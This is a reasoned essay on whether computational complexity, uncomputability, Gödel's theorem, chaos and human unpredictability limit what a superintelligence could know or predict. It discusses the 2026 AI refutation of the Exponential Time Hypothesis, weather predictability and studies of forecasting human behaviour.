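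Complexity theory has no bearing on the fourth and fifth premises, which concern the world. A slightly better bid wins the whole contract. Small advantages also compound, so an investor who earns 10% a year instead of 7% has about 16 times as much after a century. The seventh premise fails for a related reason, because one extra competent engineer changes little in most countries but a million would change a great deal.

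Branwen concludes that any one of these objections destroys the argument. That is a little too strong, because showing that some tasks escape a limit doesn't show that most do, and nobody has counted how many do. But the argument works only if being slightly better at hard problems never matters much, and human history makes that difficult to believe. Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, adds that P ≠ NP would limit brains and computers alike. To outdo people, machines would need only better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us.

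### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A stronger version of the complexity argument could have used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. P ≠ NP would mean that no polynomial-time method solves 3-SAT. Under the much stronger ETH, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero.

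The 1985 method in the table takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, or 2 to the power 0.69n, and later methods lowered the 0.69. ETH allowed for such progress but implied that this number could never approach zero. Until 2026, a writer on superintelligence could have said, with most experts in agreement, that even the greatest mind would face exponential growth on this problem.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow sets out OpenAI's result on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The model found a method that solves 3-SAT and also counts the solutions, as well as doing the same for conditions with any fixed number of parts. Apart from a much smaller factor, the number of steps is at most 2 to the power

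c × n × (log log n) / √(log n),

where c is now a fixed constant in the method's running time. The square root at the bottom grows faster than the double logarithm at the top, so the number multiplying n eventually falls below any positive value, and ETH does not allow that. The "strong" version of the hypothesis, which concerns conditions with more parts, falls too.

Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's method on 16 October with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output, or roughly ten million words. The announced running time has the same form as OpenAI's. Both companies also produced versions of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs, and a month later Cook reported in *An elementary refutation of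 ETH* (2026) that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary proof of 18 pages. Kintali's proof uses sparsification, which splits a formula into simpler ones. Impagliazzo and Paturi developed this technique with Francis Zane while studying how hard such problems are.

Few specialists had expected this. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow wrote that researchers couldn't be completely confident in assumptions such as strong ETH but were unlikely to disprove them soon. About two years before the refutation, Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with him, drafted a list of his beliefs, which he published afterwards in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The list included ETH and two other conjectures, both of which were disproved in the same month using methods found by an Anthropic model.

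One of the two is about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The familiar method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and researchers believed that no method could lower the exponent at all, but the new one takes about n^1.9992. The other is about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995. Also in October, another AI proof showed that the Unique Games Conjecture, a fourth favourite of Gasarch's, is true.

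### What the refutation changed

For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is about 1% smaller than n². Any extra work in the new 3SUM method could easily cancel that saving. The new 3-SAT methods are even further from practical use. With base-2 logarithms, the factor multiplying c × n in the formula above is 1 for 65,536 variables and falls to a half only at about 10⁷⁷ variables.

The real constants make matters much worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that its method uses brute force on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ (about 10³⁹⁴⁵⁶) variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could ever write down a formula on which the method would help. Szeider published a short program that reproduces this threshold. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*,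 reports that Anthropic's method overtakes brute force only above 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, and credits the figure to the company's own analysis. This figure is second-hand, but the conclusion would be the same if the true figure were 10¹⁰⁰.

A limit that most experts believed in has disappeared, but every computer that solves 3-SAT problems should keep using the same methods. Those programs were already solving large practical formulas when people still believed ETH. Anyone who used ETH to predict what a superintelligence could do would have relied on a false premise, and they would have learned almost nothing about what machines can do from finding out that it was false.

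That may change, because the first method to break a barrier is often impractical. In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan found the first polynomial-time method for linear programming, which companies use to plan production and transport. It was too slow to be useful, but within five years Narendra Karmarkar had a method that worked well in practice. Nobody yet knows whether the ideas behind the 3-SAT result will also lead to a practical method.

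The effect on theorists was immediate. *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (Novaknown, 2026) cites Anthropic's count of more than 800 papers that assume ETH or something stronger. Many of these papers show that if ETH is true, some other problem has no fast solution. One such problem is finding k people in a crowd of n who all know each other. Checking every group takes about nᵏ steps, and ETH implied that no method could do essentially better. Fortnow points out that such conclusions may still be true, but ETH no longer supports them.

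### Why P versus NP is still open

The new 3-SAT method is far too slow to show that P equals NP, because its number of steps eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, even n¹⁰⁰. It also does not speed up every problem in NP. A natural way to turn the travelling salesman problem into a logical formula uses one variable for each combination of a city and a place in the route, so 1,000 cities need a million variables. That increase more than cancels the saving. Fortnow notes that a comparable improvement for all of NP would require a 3-SAT method vastly faster than this one.

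Refuting ETH required the models to find one good method, whereas proving P ≠ NP requires ruling out every possible fast method, including those nobody has imagined. One published article claimed to have done this by showing that satisfiability problems need something close to exhaustive search. Eric Allender and Ryan Williams explained in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (2025) that the article made an unwarranted assumption about all possible methods. OpenAI's hundreds of results from earlier in October 2026 did not include a proof of P ≠ NP either, "surely not for lack of trying", in Aaronson's words.

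Gasarch gives a reason to keep trusting P ≠ NP even though ETH turned out to be false. Many people have failed to find fast methods for NP-complete problems, but he finds it more persuasive that a fast method for any one of them would solve everything in NP. If P = NP, a great many apparently unrelated problems would all be easy, and nobody would have noticed. His other three conjectures had no comparable support. For example, about 15 to 20 problems have faster methods if and only if 3SUM does, and no theorem ties 3SUM to anything as broad as NP. He still doesn't call any of this a proof. To replace ETH, he suggests the weaker conjecture that, for some c between 0 and 1, no method solves 3-SAT in about 2 to the power nᶜ steps. For 3SUM, he proposes that nobody will get below n^1.5, at least until an AI does.

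### Wiedermann's computability argument

In *A Computability Argument Against Superintelligence* (2012), the Czech computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann looks for a limit that no faster method could remove. He models minds as systems that interact with the world and change over time, and ranks them in an infinite hierarchy by which problems they could solve in principle. He places an upper bound on human-level intelligence at the level logicians call Σ₂, and counts only minds above the human level as superintelligent. Some problems in Σ₂ grow in difficulty faster than any computable function, as the Busy Beaver numbers do. Wiedermann concludes that even exponential growth in computing power would not get machines to the next level.

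A typical Σ₂ question is whether a given program has any input on which it would run for ever. This is harder than the halting problem. Someone with a complete list of which programs halt on which inputs could check the inputs one by one. They would eventually find an input that makes the program run for ever, if there is one, but otherwise they would never stop searching.

Wiedermann is right that faster computers don't make uncomputable problems computable. But his conclusion depends on a special meaning of "superintelligence". A system could design better medicines than 20,000 experts, prove more theorems and win every negotiation without moving up a level in his hierarchy.

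His placement of people is also only an upper bound. Nobody can reliably answer every Σ₂ question, or even every halting question. Even in a century, a person answers only finitely many questions, and an ordinary computer with a long enough table of answers could reproduce all of those answers. A machine could therefore far surpass actual human performance without exceeding the bound.

### Does Gödel's theorem separate people from machines?

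In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved a limit on mathematical proof. If a program could list a set of axioms, and the axioms are strong enough for basic arithmetic and never lead to a contradiction, then some true statements about whole numbers can't be proved from them. Adding one of these statements as a new axiom still leaves others unprovable, because the theorem applies to the enlarged set too.

The Busy Beaver function gives a concrete example. According to Aaronson, Elliot Glazer has shown that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle the value of BB(230). The first result of this kind, which Aaronson and Adam Yedidia proved in 2016, needed about 8,000 states. The usual approach is to design a small machine that searches for a contradiction in the axioms and stops if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but the axioms can't prove that it does, because by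 another theorem of Gödel's they can't prove their own consistency.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem separates human minds from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the idea. A machine that proves theorems from fixed, consistent axioms can never prove its own Gödel sentence, a statement that is true exactly when those axioms can't prove it. Lucas held that a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true, and he concluded that no machine, however powerful, can match the human mind. If he were right, people would have an ability that no artificial superintelligence running on a computer could acquire.

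The mathematician can see that the sentence is true only by knowing that the axioms are consistent. Without that knowledge, the mathematician can prove only that the sentence is true if the axioms are consistent, and the machine can prove that as well. People may feel sure that a short list of familiar axioms is consistent. But a description of everything that a human mind or a large AI system would accept as true might run to billions of lines, and nobody could tell by inspection whether it contained a contradiction. A person who confidently says that Glazer's machine will never stop is trusting set theory. That trust may well be justified, but a computer could be programmed to make the same assumption.

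Lucas's argument also needs a machine that never makes a mistake, since Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent axioms. Turing had noticed this by 1947, when he said in a lecture that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. A system that is free to guess can correctly answer a question it cannot prove, but it will sometimes be wrong. Language models work this way, and so do mathematicians when they judge that an unproved statement is probably true. Most complexity theorists made that judgement about the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 27 years.

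## Chaos and the limits of prediction

In a chaotic system, a forecast can fail because the facts behind it are very slightly wrong, even when the calculations are easy. This differs from complexity, which makes some questions hard even for someone who has all the facts.

A simple rule shows how chaos limits prediction. The rule multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten, drops the whole-number part and repeats with the result. Starting from 0.736291, the first three results are 0.36291, 0.6291 and 0.291. Someone who knows the starting number only to six decimal places can predict the first few results well. After six steps, none of the digits they knew remain, and the result could be anything between 0 and 1. Measuring a seventh digit takes ten times the precision and lets them predict only one more step.

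A system is chaotic when it follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, yet tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. The definition includes bounds because exponential growth alone doesn't make a system hard to predict. Two savings accounts that start a penny apart also drift apart exponentially, but their balances are easy to predict.

The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures how fast the differences grow. If a forecast starts with a small error, the error after time t is roughly

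initial error × e^(λt).

In a chaotic system λ is positive. If it is 0.69 per day, errors double daily. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate. Setting the expression above equal to that tolerance and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

t = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error).

The time over which a forecast stays useful grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurement extends it very slowly. If errors double every day, cutting the initial error to a tenth adds 3.3 days, and adding ten days takes about a thousandfold improvement. Cleverer analysis can reduce the initial error, but the error growth rate, λ, is a property of the system and is the same for every observer.

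### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts applies this reasoning to a simplified game of pinball. Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board. Each has a radius of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them are 5 centimetres wide. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Two balls moving toward a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance apart, hit it at slightly different points. Because the disk is curved, its surface faces a slightly different way at each point. For a head-on hit, the difference in angle is the gap between the paths divided by the disk's radius, and for a glancing hit it is larger. Reflection doubles the difference. With a radius of 2 centimetres and 5 centimetres to the next disk, the paths therefore separate by at least 2 × 5 / 2, or five times the original gap.

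An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in 12 bounces. The error is then 2.4 centimetres, more than the radius of a disk, so a ball aimed at the centre of the next disk could miss it completely. The formula gives the same answer and shows that other levels of precision would change it little.

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
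|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 0.1 millimetre | 3.3 |
| 0.001 millimetres | 6.2 |
| An atom's width (10⁻¹⁰ metres) | 11.9 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ metres | 21.9 |

Going from a tenth of a millimetre to an atom's width is a millionfold gain in precision, and it buys fewer than nine bounces.

AI Impacts treats an atom's width as the smallest error any player could achieve, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which fixing a ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. That limit is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle alone would allow errors as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ metres. Heat and rough surfaces would probably spoil the shot long before a player reached that precision. Even without them, ten million times more precision would add only ten bounces, so the argument still holds.

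### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is a harder test because nobody can derive its λ in a few lines. Forecasters have long put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces this figure to the 1960s, when errors in a computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. This growth rate alone doesn't make two weeks a fixed limit, because under the formula better measurement would always extend the forecast range.

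In 1969 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT and a pioneer of chaos theory, argued that errors in small features of the atmosphere grow much faster than errors in large ones, and that they spread from small features to large. Suppose, to use invented figures, that errors take a week to spread from storms to continent-sized weather systems, half a week from clouds to storms, a quarter of a week at the scale below that, and so on. The total never exceeds two weeks, however small the first error, which is a reason to expect a barrier to prediction. If the atmosphere works like this, the formula overestimates how far ahead we can predict, because λ rises as the error shrinks.

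Selz and Craig tested this in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026) using ICON, a German forecasting model based on the physics of the atmosphere. They ran sets of five almost identical simulations, shrinking the initial differences with each set from the size of today's measurement errors to a thousandth of that. The horizon lengthened as the formula predicts until the differences were about a tenth of today's errors, then levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact figure depends on how much error a user will accept. The simulations were also too coarse to show individual storm clouds, because finer ones need too much computing power.

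*What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (2019) reached a similar result with other physics-based models. It found that current forecasts are skilful for about ten days and that cutting the initial error tenfold would extend that range by up to five days. Kerry Emanuel of MIT, a co-author, told Penn State that the limit is around two weeks "even in principle".

An argument about energy gives a much longer limit. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* reports on work by Zoltan Toth and Wei Zhang, who reason that sunlight carries random quantum details into the atmosphere. They calculate that sunlight replaces all the atmosphere's energy in about 129 days, after which no trace of its earlier state can remain. If they are right, no forecast of daily weather could reach further than that, but the growth of ordinary errors could still ruin every forecast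 months earlier.

### Forecasts fitted with hindsight

GraphCast, an AI model that learned to forecast from records of past weather, has made a new kind of test possible because researchers can calculate how any small change to its starting conditions would alter its forecast. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used this to search for better starting conditions. For each of 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, they compared the forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting conditions to shrink the error, and repeated the process many times.

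The adjusted forecasts had an average of 86% less error at ten days, and all 732 improved by at least 77%. In 61 longer runs, which Vonich and Hakim fitted to 32 days of weather, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors. Vonich and Hakim concluded that starting conditions exist from which the large-scale weather is predictable a month ahead.

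Nobody could have issued these forecasts, because finding the starting conditions required knowing the later weather, as Vonich and Hakim acknowledge. This also affects how much the experiment can show about the atmosphere. The runs they fitted to only 14 days of weather kept some advantage until about day 30, well past the period used for fitting. But a forecast steered close to the real weather of day 14 ought to do well for a couple more weeks, just as a new forecast made on day 14 would.

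The adjustments may also have corrected GraphCast's own faults rather than errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day.

Vonich and Hakim followed this up in November 2026 with *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, in which they adjusted GraphCast itself and left the starting conditions unchanged. Over 36 starting dates, this cut the ten-day error by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting conditions and 80% for adjusting both. If either adjustment works equally well, its success doesn't show whether the error came from the model or the starting conditions.

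Vonich and Hakim next accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. GraphCast's gain from the new starting conditions alone dropped from 79% to 31%. They now say they can't separate real correction from overfitting, in which the changes fit one particular stretch of weather but capture nothing more general. They add that this casts doubt on their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result.

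### What AI weather models leave out

AI weather models also seem to lack the process thought to set the two-week limit. Selz and Craig gave six of them the same tiny initial differences as ICON. None consistently reproduced the butterfly effect, in which minute errors grow very fast at small scales and then spread to large ones. Some behaved as though better measurement could extend forecasts indefinitely. In others, the gains from better measurement levelled off, but because of numerical noise, which in two cases vanished when Selz and Craig ran the model on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four models that produce a range of possible forecasts, using a single five-day period. These models also reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors poorly.

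In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) blame coarse-graining, which means describing a system by its large or slow features without the fine detail. The records that AI models learn from omit the smallest and fastest motions of the air. The researchers tested this idea on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on the complete data showed explosive error growth, as the toy system does, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on only the slow variables at longer intervals.

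Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version that moves forward 24 hours per step gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves forward one hour per step gave them for only 2.0 days. The one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, which gives errors more chances to build up, so these two figures would not be convincing without the toy system.

An AI model can therefore forecast well partly because it leaves out the effects of tiny disturbances, but this makes it poor evidence about whether those disturbances matter in the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim addressed this in their first paper, suggesting that small errors may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought, since their forecasts tracked the real atmosphere. This would be persuasive if overfitting could not explain the match, but their later work does not rule it out. About two weeks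 is still the best-supported estimate of the limit for forecasting daily weather, though it is much less certain than the limit in pinball. Accurate month-long forecasts made in advance would be far better evidence against it than more experiments with hindsight.

### Can a forecaster know its own horizon?

Ganguly (2025) argues in *Dual Computational Horizons* that chaos and the limits of logic together mean that an intelligent system cannot, in general, work out how far ahead it can predict. To be sure of how far, the system would have to establish that its forecasts stay within an acceptable margin of error for every possible starting point and at every moment up to that time. Ganguly links this task to the halting problem and Gödel's theorems, and concludes that no method can do it for every chaotic environment.

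The paper only sketches a proof, and the sketch has a gap. By Ganguly's own version of the horizon formula, the error must exceed the tolerance by a definite time. A system that knew λ would then have only a finite period to check, so it is unclear why the check might never end. The difficulty could come from not knowing λ or the rules of the environment, but the sketch does not develop that case.

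Even a complete proof would add little to what chaos already implies. Like Turing's proof about halting, it would still allow answers in particular cases, and the pinball calculation shows that a horizon can be easy to estimate. Weather services estimate theirs by comparing past forecasts with what happened. They can't prove that next month's forecasts will be as good, but they can plan without proof, and so could a superintelligence.

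### "Superintelligence is not omniscience"

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and wrote that nothing would be uncertain to it. Heninger and Johnson (2023) reply in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that a mind might predict the future exactly if it knew the present exactly, but that if its knowledge were only approximate, its predictions would not stay even approximately right. Chaos eventually makes small uncertainties large, and some uncertainty always remains because every instrument has finite precision, every theory has been tested only under some conditions, and heat and quantum effects add noise.

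They apply this to a mind with unlimited memory and computing power, bound only by the laws of physics. Any limit on what that mind can predict would also apply to every less capable mind. They suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable too.

The conclusion in the title of Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence is not omniscience* is secure but modest. As one reader objects in the comments on the forum LessWrong, a mind could fall far short of omniscience and still be far ahead of people. Heninger and Johnson also make a stronger claim, that intelligence becomes much less useful when it cannot produce better predictions to plan with. Whether that is true depends on how much prediction a good plan needs.

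### Acting without a long forecast

Expert pinball players need to predict surprisingly little. AI Impacts describes how they catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it, so the ball rarely enters the chaotic part of the board. Similarly, a roof protects people from the weather without a forecast, and the smallpox vaccine works without one too. Another LessWrong commenter suggests asking a trustworthy superintelligence for plans that don't rely on predicting the unpredictable.

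Control can also replace prediction. If the pinball player could see the ball after every bounce and nudge it back to within a tenth of a millimetre of its course, the error would grow to about half a millimetre before the next correction, and the ball could stay between the disks indefinitely. The player would need to predict only one bounce ahead. In general, a forecast only has to reach the next chance to correct, which may come much sooner than the end of the plan.

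Some systems can even be stabilised without anyone watching them. A rod standing on a hinge normally topples over, but shaking the hinge up and down fast enough keeps the rod upright.

Some commenters go further and say that chaotic systems can be steered, since a tiny push can have an enormous effect. Others reply that steering requires knowing the system well enough to calculate that effect, and continuing to intervene, because the system drifts off course once the interventions stop. This reply is strongest for large, open systems. Anyone trying to divert a storm with a small puff of air would have to account for every bird and lorry producing puffs of the same size. Other agents can also push back, and those who react faster may cancel out the intervention without being especially clever.

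Reacting well is a skill that intelligence could improve. Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, compares managing risk to riding a motorcycle on a mountain road, where safety depends on constantly watching and adjusting. He wants forecasters to work more like doctors, who can recognise that a patient is in danger without predicting the day of a heart attack. Before a sudden change, many systems recover more slowly from small shocks, and their fluctuations grow. Sornette says his group used similar signs to warn of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of large falls in Chinese shares. He does not say how many false alarms the group raised, so these successes are weak evidence that the method is reliable.

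### Predicting averages instead of details

Coarse-graining helps people as well as AI models. Sornette gives the example of the air in a room. Its molecules move chaotically, and nobody could follow one for long, but its pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law. Similarly, no one can say whether it will rain in London on a given day three years from now, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January there.

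This makes some forecasts possible beyond the two-week limit. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained an AI model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere, two weeks to two months ahead. It beat the leading European physics-based system on several measures at five to six weeks ahead. These forecasts describe broader patterns, so the limit on predicting daily weather still holds.

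However, a model that produces good daily forecasts may not produce good averages. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) ran eight leading AI models for a simulated year. Such models forecast well for up to 15 days, but over longer runs they often become unstable, and some fail to reproduce the seasons.

Heninger and Johnson also point out that even averages can be unpredictable. Some chaotic systems can settle into any of several long-term patterns depending on how they start, and in others the pattern keeps changing unpredictably. A superintelligence might notice regularities in these systems that people have missed, but chaos would still prevent it from predicting some details.

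The limit matters most when someone has to commit to one action far in advance and the outcome depends on a detail. Suppose a couple must choose a Saturday next June for an outdoor wedding. A superintelligence could estimate the chance of rain very well, but it could not tell them which Saturdays will be dry, so it would probably recommend hiring a marquee.

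## How predictable people are

The claim that human unpredictability is valuable holds only if people are unpredictable. That depends on both what is being predicted and who is predicting it. For example, a phone company can usually predict where a customer will be at three in the morning, but not whether she will lose her job next year.

Forecasts about people fail for at least four reasons, and a more capable forecaster could overcome some of them more easily than others.

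| Source of unpredictability | Example | What a forecaster would need |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | A doctor doesn't know that a patient has stopped taking his tablets | The missing facts |
| Chaotic or noisy brains | A tired shopper takes one of two identical tins | Measurements of the brain that may be physically impossible |
| Deliberate concealment | A poker player bluffs | A way past the other player's defences |
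| Defiance of a forecast | A child hears that she will choose chocolate, and asks for vanilla | To keep the forecast secret |

Most studies measure only how often forecasts fail, so it takes further evidence to work out why.

### Where people go

Mobile phone companies record which tower handles each call. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song et al. (2010) used three months of these records to estimate how well anyone could predict a person's location from hour to hour. They started with 50,000 people who used their phones often and kept the 45,000 with the most complete records.

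Song et al. measured entropy, the average amount of new information in each update of a person's location. If people moved at random among the places they visit, a typical update would carry six bits of information, equivalent to a choice among 2⁶, or 64, places. Once they accounted for the order and timing of the visits, the typical figure fell to 0.8 bits, equivalent to a choice among 2^0.8, or 1.74, places. They then used a theorem called Fano's inequality to convert entropy into the highest success rate any forecaster could achieve, which was about 93%. This limit was much the same for people who regularly covered hundreds of kilometres as for people who stayed within ten.

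Song et al. calculated the 93% as an upper limit on accuracy, but did not build a model that reached it. Guessing that each person was at their most frequent location for that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time. In *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, Lu, Wetter and colleagues later calculated a limit of 88% for 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire. They found that simple models based on people's recent locations were right at least 87% of the time.

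The 2010 data look crude compared with data from newer phones. Each tower covered about three square kilometres, so someone who walked to a pub three streets away might not appear to have moved. The records also gave no location for about 70% of a typical user's hours, so Song et al. had to estimate what complete records would have shown.

Song et al. call their 93% ceiling a fundamental limit, but it applies only to a forecaster who knows nothing except a person's past movements. Someone who could also read her diary would know about Thursday's dental appointment and might do better.

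### How lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 tested a much harder kind of forecast. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams used data on 4,242 American families to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The data covered the child's life from birth to age nine, with 12,942 variables for each family. The teams could train their models on the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers tested the models on other families.

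The score, R², is 0 for predicting the average for every family and 1 for predicting every outcome exactly. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes, according to slides from the US child-health institute NICHD (2024). A score of 0.19 means the typical error was only about 10% smaller than if the team had predicted the average grade for every child. A simple model with four variables, three about the mother and one about how the child or family was doing when the child was nine, did almost as well as the best entries.

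The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. This suggests the main problem was the data rather than any team's lack of skill. Because all the teams had the same data, the result doesn't show that the children's lives were inherently unpredictable.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, investigated by interviewing 40 of the families, most of them chosen because the best model had been badly wrong about the child's grades. They divide the average squared error of a forecast into two parts:

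prediction error = irreducible error + learning error.

Suppose a hundred children have identical files, and their grades range from 1.5 to 3.9 with an average of 2.8 (invented figures). The best possible forecast from the file is 2.8 for each child. The spread of grades around 2.8 causes the irreducible error. If a model forecasts 3.0 instead, the extra error is learning error.

Several interviews revealed what the files had left out. Bella's father died unexpectedly after the last survey the teams could use, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles usually did well at his online school, but he spent the term in question in the basement playing video games. The model predicted an average grade of 3.15, and he got 1.75. Hennessey had said on the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. That answer could not show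 that the two physically fought and that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

"Irreducible" therefore means irreducible with this file. A better questionnaire could have captured Hennessey's situation, but no questionnaire at age nine could have recorded what happened to Charles at 15.

More questions would not necessarily have produced better forecasts, because a model also needs enough examples to learn how the answers relate to outcomes. Even if all 12,942 variables had been yes-or-no questions, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible combinations of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A forecaster with a good theory of how lives unfold could ignore most of these combinations, but Lundberg and colleagues see no sign that anyone has such a theory.

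The Challenge took place before today's language models, so its scores show what the methods of 2017 could do. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that essays by people born in Britain in 1958 could be used to predict their cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessment, or better. Earlier statistical methods could make little use of an essay. But ability and education are fairly stable, so this doesn't show that a model could have foreseen Charles's term in the basement.

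### Choices in the laboratory

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, the best-known model for predicting short-term choices. Centaur is the language model Llama with extra training on the results of 160 psychological experiments, which contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Many of these choices come from "bandit" tasks, in which a person repeatedly chooses between options, such as slot machines, and has to learn which pays best.

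Before each choice, Centaur assigns a probability to every possible response. Binz and colleagues tested it on people whose data it had not seen and scored it by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's actual response. Centaur scored 0.44, and the models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks scored 0.56. These scores correspond to probabilities of about 64% and 57%, which are averages over tasks of very different difficulty and not the share of choices each model guessed correctly. Centaur did better than the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

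Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, object that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving like a person. In one of their tests, the first of two slot machines pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and the odds switch after 50 rounds. A forecaster who always expects a player to repeat the previous choice will be right most of the time, but a simulated player that follows the same rule will never switch machines. When Centaur played with only its own past choices to go on, some runs stayed with the first machine long after the odds had switched.

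Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play alone, and reported human-like results on a task in which players decide how much to explore. Namazova and colleagues found that it behaved very differently from people on the same task. Their criticism weakens the case for using Centaur in place of volunteers more than the case for using it to predict what people will do, because predictions can usually draw on what a person has done so far.

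In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four of the tasks that Centaur predicted best, or replaced them with a command always to answer "J". Centaur's predictions got worse but were still better than those of the specialised models on all four tasks. On two tasks, this was true even when Centaur was given only the sequence of keys people had pressed. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns and doesn't really understand the tasks.

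That counts against Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it also suggests that people are more predictable than they may realise. If earlier key presses help to predict the next one without any information about what the keys mean, people must be repeating or alternating in regular ways. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) criticises Centaur for predicting behaviour without a proposed mechanism, but predictions can succeed without one. Mechanisms matter more when circumstances change, and Centaur's results on unfamiliar tasks are mixed. It did well on a three-option bandit task that was new to it, but Namazova and colleagues found that it did worse than a specialised model on an unfamiliar card-sorting test.

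### Simulating a particular person

The only information Centaur has about the people it predicts is what they have done in the experiment. A forecaster with detailed knowledge of a person might do better. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. In their study, 1,052 American adults each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours and answered surveys. In the latest version, the researchers give each person's material to Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and ask it to answer other survey questions as that person would.

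| Method of predicting a person's answers | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Claude with age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| A smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

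Knowing someone's age, sex and race barely improved predictions. Using the full material closed two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the person's own consistency. An older statistical method without a language model scored 72.6%, using survey answers and other participants' responses. Information about the person therefore mattered more than the sophistication of the prediction method.

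People's consistency with their own earlier answers is a useful comparison for a model's accuracy, but a good enough model could predict people better than those answers do. Suppose a woman answers a yes-or-no question at random, saying "yes" nine times out of ten. Two of her answers will match only 82% of the time, but a forecaster who always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time.

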